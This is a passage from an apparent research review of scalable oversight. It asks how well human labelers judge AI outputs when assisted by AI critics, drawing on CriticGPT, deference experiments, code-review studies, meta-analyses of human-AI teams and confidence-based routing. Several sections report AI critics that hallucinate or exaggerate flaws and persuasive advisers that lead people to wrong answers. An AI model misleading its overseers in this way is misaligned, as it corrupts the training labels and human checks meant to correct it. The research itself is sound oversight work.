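A later OpenAI project suggests how to think about the choice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer for working programmers. (Trębacz also worked on CriticGPT.) They want each comment to be worth more than it costs, where its value is

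$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

The first term is the expected saving from catching a real bug, the second is the cost of checking the comment, and the third is the expected damage from a false alarm. Setting this to zero and solving for the probability gives the least reliable comment that is still worth showing:

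$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Suppose a missed bug wastes 60 minutes, a false alarm wastes 20, and an experienced programmer can check a comment in 5. A comment is worth showing if it has at least a 31% chance of being correct (25 ÷ 80). A labeler who doesn't know the library might need 25 minutes to check the same comment, which raises the threshold to 56% (45 ÷ 80). These figures are invented, but they show that the right threshold depends on who reads the critique. A critic tuned for experts will give less knowledgeable labelers too many comments that aren't worth their time.

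Trębacz and colleagues accepted missing some bugs to get fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They recommend the opposite for automated checks during training, where nobody has to read the false alarms. A critic that helps labelers falls between these cases, because its output feeds into training but a person has to check it first.

### Why labelers working alone found less

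McAleese and colleagues read through the human critiques to see why they missed so much, and identified three causes, in order of importance: labelers working alone made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked specialized knowledge, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to find. This is their impression from reading the critiques, and they didn't measure how much each cause contributed.

A critic helps with the first problem. A labeler who would have stopped after two comments starts with about four and has to check them instead of writing them. A critic also helps with bugs that are hard to find but that the labeler can confirm once they are pointed out. For example, few people would think to test `[[]] * n`, but anyone told that the inner lists are all the same list can confirm it by adding an item to the first and looking at the second.

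By contrast, missing knowledge makes labelers worse at both finding bugs and checking the critic. Someone who doesn't know a library can't find the bugs that come from misusing it or tell when a critic is wrong about it.

The encryption function with the disputed warning about the name `Crypto` shows the problem well. The critique's other substantial complaint concerned the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect whether anyone has altered the message. Simplified, the relevant lines are:

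```python
c, _ = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(m)   # when encrypting
return cipher.decrypt(c)              # when decrypting
```

The first line produces the encrypted message and the tag, then discards the tag by assigning it to an underscore. The second line decrypts without checking any tag. The complaint about the tag is therefore correct, and a labeler who knows what the tag is for can confirm it from the code. Since the critique contains at least one hallucinated flaw, it must be the warning about the name. To reject that warning, the labeler has to know, or look up, how two similarly named libraries are installed.

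Running the code doesn't show whether the warning is true, since the program works either way. A single test would settle a complaint in another of the published critiques, that a decryption function returns raw bytes instead of text. So the labelers' tools protected them against false claims about what a program does, but much less against false claims about security practice or a library's reputation. The labelers could consult reference manuals, and 50 minutes left time for it, but McAleese and colleagues don't report how often anyone did.

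OpenAI acknowledges that some of these claims get through. It lists as a limitation that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a hallucination, but doesn't say how often.

### Problems with the ratings

The raters came from the same pool as the labelers who wrote and edited the critiques. If the editor of a critique couldn't refute the warning about `Crypto`, the rater probably couldn't either, and might find no hallucinated flaws in the critique. The measured rate of such flaws therefore probably excludes some of the most convincing ones. This matters most for the teams, because an editor removes the false claims that labelers can recognize, and the remaining ones are disproportionately those a similar rater would also accept, so the team's advantage over the critic may be smaller than measured.

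The same applies to bugs that nobody noticed. Raters counted a critique as comprehensive if they knew of no severe flaw it left out. They had a description of one bug for each piece of code, but if the code contained another that labelers and critics both tend to overlook, the critique could still get full marks.

That description made the raters' work much easier than ordinary labeling. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed well on whether a critique mentioned the known bug, but significantly less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When the researchers took low-rated code straight from ChatGPT's training data, without a curated bug description, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Labelers in normal production work have no such description either. The experiment's findings about caught bugs are therefore fairly reliable. The case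 for the human editor, however, rests on the findings about false and trivial comments, which depend on the raters' less consistent judgments.

Every piece of code in the two collections also had a known bug, so the experiment, like the 2022 check on planted flaws, didn't test whether labelers would reject an entire critique when the answer had no severe flaw, as is true of many ordinary answers. Later models still frequently judge correct code as failing to meet its requirements, according to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026).

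Finally, even the teams made many mistakes. McAleese and colleagues say the absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated flaws is "still quite high", despite the improvement over ChatGPT.

### When labelers had to choose the working program

The experiment with pairs of solutions to competition problems came closer to measuring whether labelers make better judgments. One program in each pair passed the problem's tests and the other failed, so the researchers knew the right answer without needing raters.

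Labelers became much less accurate as the problems got harder, and those who saw critiques did only slightly better, by an amount that could easily be chance. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems correctly, while the critic got one attempt at each critique and usually couldn't spot what was wrong with the failing program.

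The comparison with the main experiment isn't quite fair, because the researchers used an early version of the critic without the search step. The labelers also had only 20 minutes and couldn't run the code, which would have been their best way to check a claim. Still, the test shows how much the good results depend on the critic. Labelers can improve a critique by deleting its weaker comments, but this doesn't help if none of the comments identifies the bug.

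### Larger programs and newer critics

The code in the experiment was short enough for a labeler to read several times in 50 minutes. Answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps 40 lines, and each was a single, self-contained file. McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs that span many lines or are hard to explain in one comment. OpenAI warns that on extremely complex tasks, even an expert with a critic may be unable to judge the answer.

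Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT's design wasn't suitable for deployment. Their own reviewer can search the whole code base and run programs, which helped it find more critical bugs with fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Labelers similarly keep some comments and remove others, but the programmers have an advantage because they are usually checking their own work and know what it is supposed to do. The 52.7% figure is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since programmers may act on a wrong comment or ignore one that is correct but unimportant.

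Newer critics find bugs that would have been far too hard for CriticGPT. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects and had AI reviewers examine the changes that had introduced them. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier.

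Their collection also fills a gap in the 2024 experiment, because about half of it is bugs that human reviewers missed and developers discovered only after accepting the change. The best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of them. A critic this good could show labelers many flaws they would otherwise miss. But it overlooked more than a third of these bugs, and labelers who rarely add their own comments would overlook them too. Results were much worse on a large company's private code, where reviewers more often need to understand parts of the project outside the change.

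Other tests are less favorable. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), like its predecessor, uses real defects from software projects. In it, the strongest AI reviewer detected only about a third of the known defects. The gap from Yang and colleagues' result shows that a critic's success rate depends heavily on the code it reviews. Both figures could be right, since the tests use different bugs and different reviewers.

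There is still a trade-off between finding bugs and making false claims. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that reviewers designed to catch every hidden problem can bury the real ones among spurious comments. Yang and colleagues measured only how many known bugs the reviewers found, so their results don't show how many of the other comments were false. Better critics give labelers more real bugs to keep, but they also work on longer and more specialized code, where a labeler needs more time and knowledge to recognize a false claim.

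## The case that labelers defer to claims they cannot check

The labelers in the code experiment could run programs and consult manuals, but they still accepted some false claims. Critics of the method expect labelers to do much worse when they can do neither. The experiments on critiques didn't measure how many hallucinated flaws labelers accept on material beyond their knowledge, so the evidence comes mainly from related tasks, in which people answered questions with an AI adviser, reviewed code, corrected AI-suggested data or rated a research paper.

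### Questions beyond a person's knowledge

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people can't answer. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned a language model (an OpenAI system from 2023) and answered again. The researchers suggested ways to cross-examine the model and told participants that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". When asked directly, the model was right on three of each participant's four questions.

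Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The researchers hoped this would counter confirmation bias.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| After questioning the model | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Participants learned a lot from the model, but across both groups they were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. The four-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance.

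Participants moved toward the model's answer even when it was wrong, though somewhat less than when it was right. Someone who began at 50% and moved by the average amount would end up 82% confident in the model's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A labeler reading a finished critique can't question the model in this way. Reading both arguments also seems to have helped on the questions the model got wrong, although this comes from an exploratory analysis.

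The study differs from critique-assisted labeling. Its model supported one answer to a question, whereas a critic criticizes another model's answer. Participants also had no outside sources, and their initial accuracy was barely above chance. The closest parallel is a labeler who has never used an encryption library and has to decide whether a warning about the library's name is true.

*Bias in the Loop* also found that people missed more errors when they needed knowledge of the subject to catch them. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures but presented them as an AI's suggestions. Participants caught 82% of the figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding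 the rules about which emissions count, even though those rules were on the screen.

People also rejected correct suggestions because they lacked knowledge. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

These percentages rest on very few tables. The researchers scored each person on seven, and four of those had a wrong suggestion. The study also had no comparison group that worked without suggestions. People might have got the difficult figures wrong on their own, so the 31% doesn't measure over-reliance.

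### When deferring is reasonable

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study scored 71% overall, but would have scored 75% if they had accepted every answer the model gave when asked directly. They were right in 38% of the cases where that answer was wrong (72 of 192). Together, these figures imply that they were right in about 82% of the cases where it was right. Out of every 100 questions, they corrected about 9 of the model's mistakes but got about 13 questions wrong that the model had right.

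Probability theory gives a rule for when to overrule an adviser. If *c* is the probability that the AI is right about a yes-or-no question, a person should reject its answer only if the evidence against it satisfies

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{AI wrong})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{AI right})} > \frac{c}{1-c}$$

To conclude that an AI that is right 75% of the time is probably wrong about a claim, a labeler needs evidence that is more than three times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the evidence has to be more than nine times as likely. A vague feeling that something is off doesn't meet either standard, so a labeler who accepts a claim they can't check from a usually correct critic may be acting sensibly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants in an earlier, more successful experiment did well partly by answering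 what they knew and deferring on the rest.

This defense requires a good estimate of *c* for the particular claim. Recchia and colleagues knew their model was right 75% of the time because they had the correct answers. A labeler has only a general impression of the critic's accuracy. If a critic were right about 90% of its complaints that code will crash but only 40% of its complaints about security practice, a labeler who trusted both equally would accept many false security warnings.

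Deferring may be reasonable for the labeler but of little use to the developer. A labeler who always defers produces accurate labels when the critic is accurate, but the developer could have obtained the same labels from the critic without paying anyone. When several labelers defer to the same false claim, their mistakes don't average out.

### Advisers who argue for an assigned answer

Some older experiments made deference a bad strategy by design. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a procedure called consultancy, in which an adviser argues for an answer that the researchers have assigned. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always agrees does no better than a coin. Accuracy depends entirely on how much more often the judge agrees with correct arguments than with incorrect ones:

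$$\text{accuracy} = 50\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{agreement when right} - \text{agreement when wrong})$$

Recchia and colleagues note that in Khan and colleagues' results, judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate. To see how this can happen, suppose a judge sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect arguments and accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 70%. A more persuasive adviser might raise these rates to 90% and 70%, which would lower the judge's accuracy to 60%.

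Recchia and colleagues let their model choose its own answer because an adviser that is wrong half the time poorly represents a good assistant. But consultancy does resemble labeling with a critic that has to criticize every answer, as Saunders and colleagues' critic did. When the answer has no flaws, such a critic is arguing for an assigned conclusion, and better writing makes its false complaints more convincing.

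An assertive tone can have a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in answers that language models were made to write more assertively. The annotators were judging answers rather than using critiques, so the result applies to critics only by analogy. It is still a reason to worry about critics that exaggerate problems, as McAleese and colleagues' critic sometimes did.

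### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers more time and access to the internet, which might be expected to reduce deference. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. Participants recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, read a long answer by GPT-4, updated their estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

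Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it.

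One of the questions shows how this could happen. It asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 began by noting that both sentences open with the words for "At the funeral, I". A participant can confirm this with a dictionary, but it doesn't help them choose between the sentences. The sentences differ only in whether they use *klaku* or *krixa*, so the choice depends on what those words mean. A critique can mislead in the same way if it correctly describes what a line of code does and then wrongly claims that this is dangerous. Confirming the description doesn't tell a labeler whether the code is dangerous.

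The list of points to check is the part of the study most like a critique, because it showed people where the answer might be weak. It didn't help, but experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to steer a nonexpert in a useful direction. In the first wave of participants, people with the list did slightly worse than people without it (72% versus 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and the pay.

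Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have raised the weakest participants to roughly GPT-4's level while holding back the strongest. However, ten people are too few to be sure, and the researchers didn't assign them to the group at random.

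The study shows that a labeler who spends 20 minutes checking a claim can become more confident in a wrong answer, though this isn't quite over-reliance.

### Reviewers who looked where the AI pointed

All of these people were judging claims that an AI had made, but a labeler can also miss a flaw because the critic never mentioned it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs, in 12 short programs. They collected 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

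Developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. In the third condition, the researchers wrote a review covering every planted issue, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that an AI had produced it. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they were given and add their own.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
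|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied, average | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept, average | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, typical share | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. The totals in the table give 81%, presumably because an average of percentages gives short reviews the same weight as long ones. Tufano and colleagues don't report how many of the kept issues were false, so the 89% shows that developers were willing to accept the AI's comments, but not that they accepted its errors. Some of the comments they accepted were trivial. Two outside developers rated the severity of ChatGPT's additional issues at 1.6 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.2 for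 the planted issues. One of ChatGPT's comments recommended adding explanations to code that was already clear, while ChatGPT missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

The evidence on missed flaws is stronger. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, yet developers who started from them typically finished with 50%, the same as developers who started from nothing. If they had searched as thoroughly as they would have alone, they would have found about 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50) if their discoveries were independent of ChatGPT's, or 50% if ChatGPT had found only issues they would have noticed anyway. The result should fall between these figures, but it was at the bottom of the range. Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers barely looked beyond what the AI had flagged.

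Developers who started from ChatGPT's review added fewer than five issues of their own on average, while those working alone found nearly eight. The assisted reviews also covered fewer different lines. In one program, three unaided developers raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, compared with three such issues from three developers who started from ChatGPT's review. This overlap makes each additional opinion less useful when several labelers judge the same answer.

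Developers who had ChatGPT's review took longer on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was small. Its best estimate is that the review didn't change the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error includes halving or doubling those odds.

This study is the closest in this section to critique-assisted labeling. As in the CriticGPT experiment, experienced programmers edited a pre-filled list of comments on code that they could run. The two main differences are that the developers wrote reviews but didn't rate the code, and that most of the planted issues made the code harder to maintain without making it behave wrongly.

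The results are compatible with those of McAleese and colleagues. In both experiments, people added little to the list they were given, so the outcome depended mostly on the list. Their labelers found more bugs with a critic than without one because CriticGPT caught more than unaided labelers did. ChatGPT caught slightly fewer planted issues than unaided developers, so relying on its list did not help. Developers given the complete list found nearly everything.

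A weak critic can leave out most of what a person would have noticed. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT, again using GPT-4, to review 240 proposed software changes. It recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but spotted only 10% of the issues they raised. The best reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested are far better at finding known bugs. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code before seeing the AI's review, which takes longer but keeps their own search independent.

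### Ratings based on a single critique

None of these experiments asked people to rate an answer after reading a critique, which is the arrangement that produces preference labels. The pilot in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* came closer. Three researchers and a doctoral student rated a research paper using a detailed critique by ChatGPT 5.1 that included no rating. All four could open the paper, but only two did. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought the arrangement improved their work.

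The researchers say only that the critique may have drawn the ratings together, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. They had picked the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much. Four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a critique, because unusually large disagreement is usually partly chance. The study had no group that rated the paper without a critique to test this. The original reviewers had also seen the authors' reply to their criticisms, which the new raters had not.

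Chance alone could also explain the result. Four ratings drawn at random from all eight would all be a 5 or a 6 in 15 of the 70 possible draws, or 21%. The conference's scale has no 4 or 7, so anyone who thought the paper was borderline would naturally choose a 5 or a 6.

The four raters also didn't simply adopt the AI's opinion. When the researchers separately asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. The raters, who never saw that number, read the same list of strengths and weaknesses and were much less impressed. The critique may still have influenced which issues they considered, especially for the two who didn't open the paper.

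### Attitudes and pay

In *Bias in the Loop*, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes toward AI a week before the task. Those with less favorable attitudes were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Companies that hire labelers don't usually ask them about their views of AI. More than half of the participants hadn't taken the survey on those views, and they performed much like the participants with the most favorable views. The researchers consider the unsurveyed group the best guide to the annotators a company would ordinarily get.

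Distrust helps when most suggestions are wrong. Here, four of the seven scored suggestions were, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. With a critic that is right 80% of the time, a distrustful labeler could lose more by rejecting true flaws than they gain by rejecting false ones, so it doesn't follow that companies should hire skeptics.

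Extra pay made little difference. Half of the participants were offered a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, on top of £1.95 for the task, but the offer didn't improve accuracy. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong suggestions and 55 on screens with correct ones, so the errors don't seem to have slowed them down. Recchia and colleagues offered a much larger bonus in the second wave of their online research study, $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 per question. Participants still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them.

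The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* may have been too small or seemed out of reach to most participants. The researchers also suggest that participants were already doing their best, and that the task's difficulty held them back more than a lack of motivation did.

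## Whether a labeler with a critic beats the critic alone

Most experiments compare people with AI assistance to people without it. A developer could also use the AI's verdicts without paying anyone to check them. In the code experiment, the teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, and in Recchia and colleagues' first study, people did worse than the model they consulted. Some researchers expect this whenever the AI judges better than the labeler, because the labeler then overrules too many correct verdicts. Others think people can still improve the results on part of the data, if the developer can identify which part.

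Simple arithmetic shows what they disagree about. As before, *c* is the share of items on which the AI is right. Suppose the labeler corrects a share *k* of the AI's wrong verdicts and changes a share *s* of its correct verdicts to wrong ones.

The team beats the AI only if

$$\frac{k}{s} > \frac{c}{1-c}$$

For example, a labeler who corrects 40% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overturns 8% of its correct verdicts raises the accuracy of an AI that is right 75% of the time to 79%. The same labeler lowers the accuracy of an AI that is right 90% of the time to 87%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct verdicts to overturn.

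### Results from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The researchers put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower on average than the people or AI it was compared with.

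| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most here. People working with the AI did better than either did separately when people alone were better than the AI. When the AI was better, its help improved people's results, but they still did worse than the AI alone.

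Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single research team, which used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI got 27 of every 100 birds wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors. For every 100 reviews, people wrongly overrode the AI four more times than they correctly overrode it.

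Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. To improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are, people need some idea of which of its verdicts to doubt. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether a review is fake or genuine will be right about half of the time when the AI is wrong, but will also be wrong about half of the time when the AI is right.

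The comparison with "the better of people and AI" is slightly unfair to the teams. Researchers learn which did better only after the experiment, and when the two are close, one may be ahead by luck. That probably doesn't explain a gap as large as −0.54. The age of the studies is a more serious concern. Most of the AI systems in them were not language models, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the overall deficit disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted.

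In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyze experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Fewer than a tenth of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this literature can't show whether the people were needed.

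These averages cover very different tasks. The 2024 analysis found losses on tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27) and a small gain, not clearly different from zero, on open-ended tasks (+0.19). Giving a preference label is a choice between fixed options, while writing a critique is open-ended. A labeler working with a critic might therefore write a better critique than the critic alone but give a worse rating.

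In more than 95% of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as a labeler with a critic does. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 update, teams that divided the work did better relative to the stronger partner, although this finding was exploratory and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

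### People who beat the model they consulted

The best-known result on the other side comes from Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which followed a proposal called sandwiching. Researchers pick tasks where a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants have to get good answers out of the model without expert help, and the researchers check those answers against ones known to be correct.

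Bowman and colleagues gave participants two sets of multiple-choice questions. One came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialized subjects. The other was about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. They could question a language model however they liked. With its help, they scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

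The experiment was small, with five people per task answering 100 questions each. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each task who had done far better than the others without the model (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories). Both had scored higher than the model on their own, so they didn't fit an experiment about people who know less than the model. Leaving them out increases the measured gain from working with the model. It probably doesn't inflate the lead over the model alone, since people who could beat it unaided would presumably have beaten it with help too.

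Recchia and colleagues obtained the data and counted the messages participants had sent. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The gap was wider in a second dataset from the same researchers, with 3.6 messages before a correct answer and 5.8 before a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues think many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. If so, participants working with the model could outperform the model alone without judging its arguments well.

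The message counts are only weak evidence for this. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the same pattern would appear if participants had cross-examined the model skillfully whenever they were unsure. Four or five messages are also more than anyone needs just to ask for an answer. On the stories, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't cover that task. Participants could look at the text, so they may have combined the model's summary with their own reading.

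### Why the lead would shrink

Even if only some participants answered what they knew and deferred on the rest, it is worth seeing what happens to that strategy as models improve. Take an invented participant who feels sure about 45 questions out of 100, is right on 40 of those, and accepts the AI's answer on the other 55. If the AI is right on a share *m* of questions, whether or not the participant knows the answer, then

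$$\text{team accuracy} = 0.40 + 0.55\,m$$

| AI alone | Team | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.0% | +13.0 |
| 80% | 84.0% | +4.0 |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 |
| 98% | 93.9% | −4.1 |

The participant's knowledge is the same in every row, but the more accurate the AI is, the less often the participant knows an answer that the AI gets wrong. The lead disappears once the AI is right 89% of the time, which is the participant's accuracy on the questions they feel sure about (40 out of 45). Beyond that point, their five confident mistakes outweigh what their knowledge adds. In practice the lead might end sooner, because models probably learn commonly known facts early.

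A labeler who has worked with an obscure library can correct a critic that has never encountered it, but loses that advantage once a newer critic knows the library too. This is why Recchia and colleagues doubt that the 2022 result will last. In their own first study, where participants started out knowing little, participants with a critic did no better than the critic alone.

The example also suggests that it would be better for people to decide only the items on which they are more accurate than the AI. The hotel reviews show that people can be bad at choosing those items, but the AI's uncertainty may help identify them.

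### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues tested this on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged whether it was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that newer ones have long since replaced. The researchers had trained it on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and rated the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. It did this 50 times for every sentence. A program discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average, and the most common rating became the AI's verdict. Its confidence was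 the level of agreement among those attempts:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{number of attempts that gave the majority rating}}{\text{number of usable attempts}}$$

If 30 of 33 attempts end in "accurate", confidence is 0.91, and if only 20 do, it is 0.61. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 when there are two possible ratings.

The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. The researchers then recruited 475 people online, screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, to do their own research without seeing the AI's work. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received between five and six ratings on average, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, still below the AI's accuracy.) If five raters who are each right 75% of the time made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 90%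 of the time, so these raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences.

Under confidence-based routing, the developer keeps the AI's verdict where confidence is high and uses the people's majority vote elsewhere. Jain and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.62, which sent 280 sentences to people.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People correct (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
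| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 (calculated) | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Routing was right 89.3% of the time, a small but statistically significant improvement on the AI alone. The raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they judged only the sentences on which they were more accurate. When they could also see quotations that the AI had found, routing was right 91.3% of the time.

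The improvement from 87.7% to 89.3% amounts to about 30 more sentences judged correctly. At five to six ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, rating the 280 sentences takes about 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct verdict. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much damage a wrong label does.

Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. They acknowledge this, and found that a range of cutoffs below 0.74 beat the AI alone. Later, raters from the same pool, who now had more practice, judged the sentences without help. Their individual accuracy was 82.7%, and routing with the original cutoff reached 90.3%. The first result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of those raters, but this doesn't show the cutoff would work on new sentences.

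The reference labels could also favor people. If the trained raters and the online raters shared a misconception, the AI would count as wrong for disagreeing with both. The researchers reviewed some of the reference labels and found them very accurate.

### What the gain depends on

Routing works only if the AI is less confident on the items it gets wrong. Jain and colleagues describe their AI as fairly well calibrated, meaning it was right about as often as its confidence implied. If its confidence had been unrelated to its accuracy, the 280 sentences would have been a random sample, and giving them to people would have lowered accuracy by about a point, to 86.7%. Many other AI raters may be less well calibrated.

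For routing to help, people and the AI must also make different mistakes. The AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on low-confidence sentences than on high-confidence ones, while people's was only 11 points lower. If people's accuracy had dropped as much as the AI's, they would have remained less accurate than the AI, and routing would have gained nothing. The two sets of mistakes did overlap somewhat, since unaided raters also did worse on the low-confidence sentences that the AI got wrong.

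Agreement among repeated attempts can't reveal a mistake that the AI makes every time. Of the roughly 236 sentences it got wrong, about 111 were low-confidence and 125 were not, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person.

Jain and colleagues used an AI that checked facts, and none of these experiments tried routing with a critic. A developer could run a critic several times on the same answer and send the answer to labelers only if some but not all of the runs report a severe flaw. Fewer correct answers would then be exposed to labelers' mistakes. But if the critic hallucinated a severe flaw in every run, that flaw would affect the label without a labeler checking it.

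### Whether people will still be needed

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary as AI raters improve, partly because an AI that is better overall may still fail unexpectedly on certain problems. Their results support this for one AI and one task. A better AI would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct, although the practiced raters show that people can improve too. They concede that if AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions.

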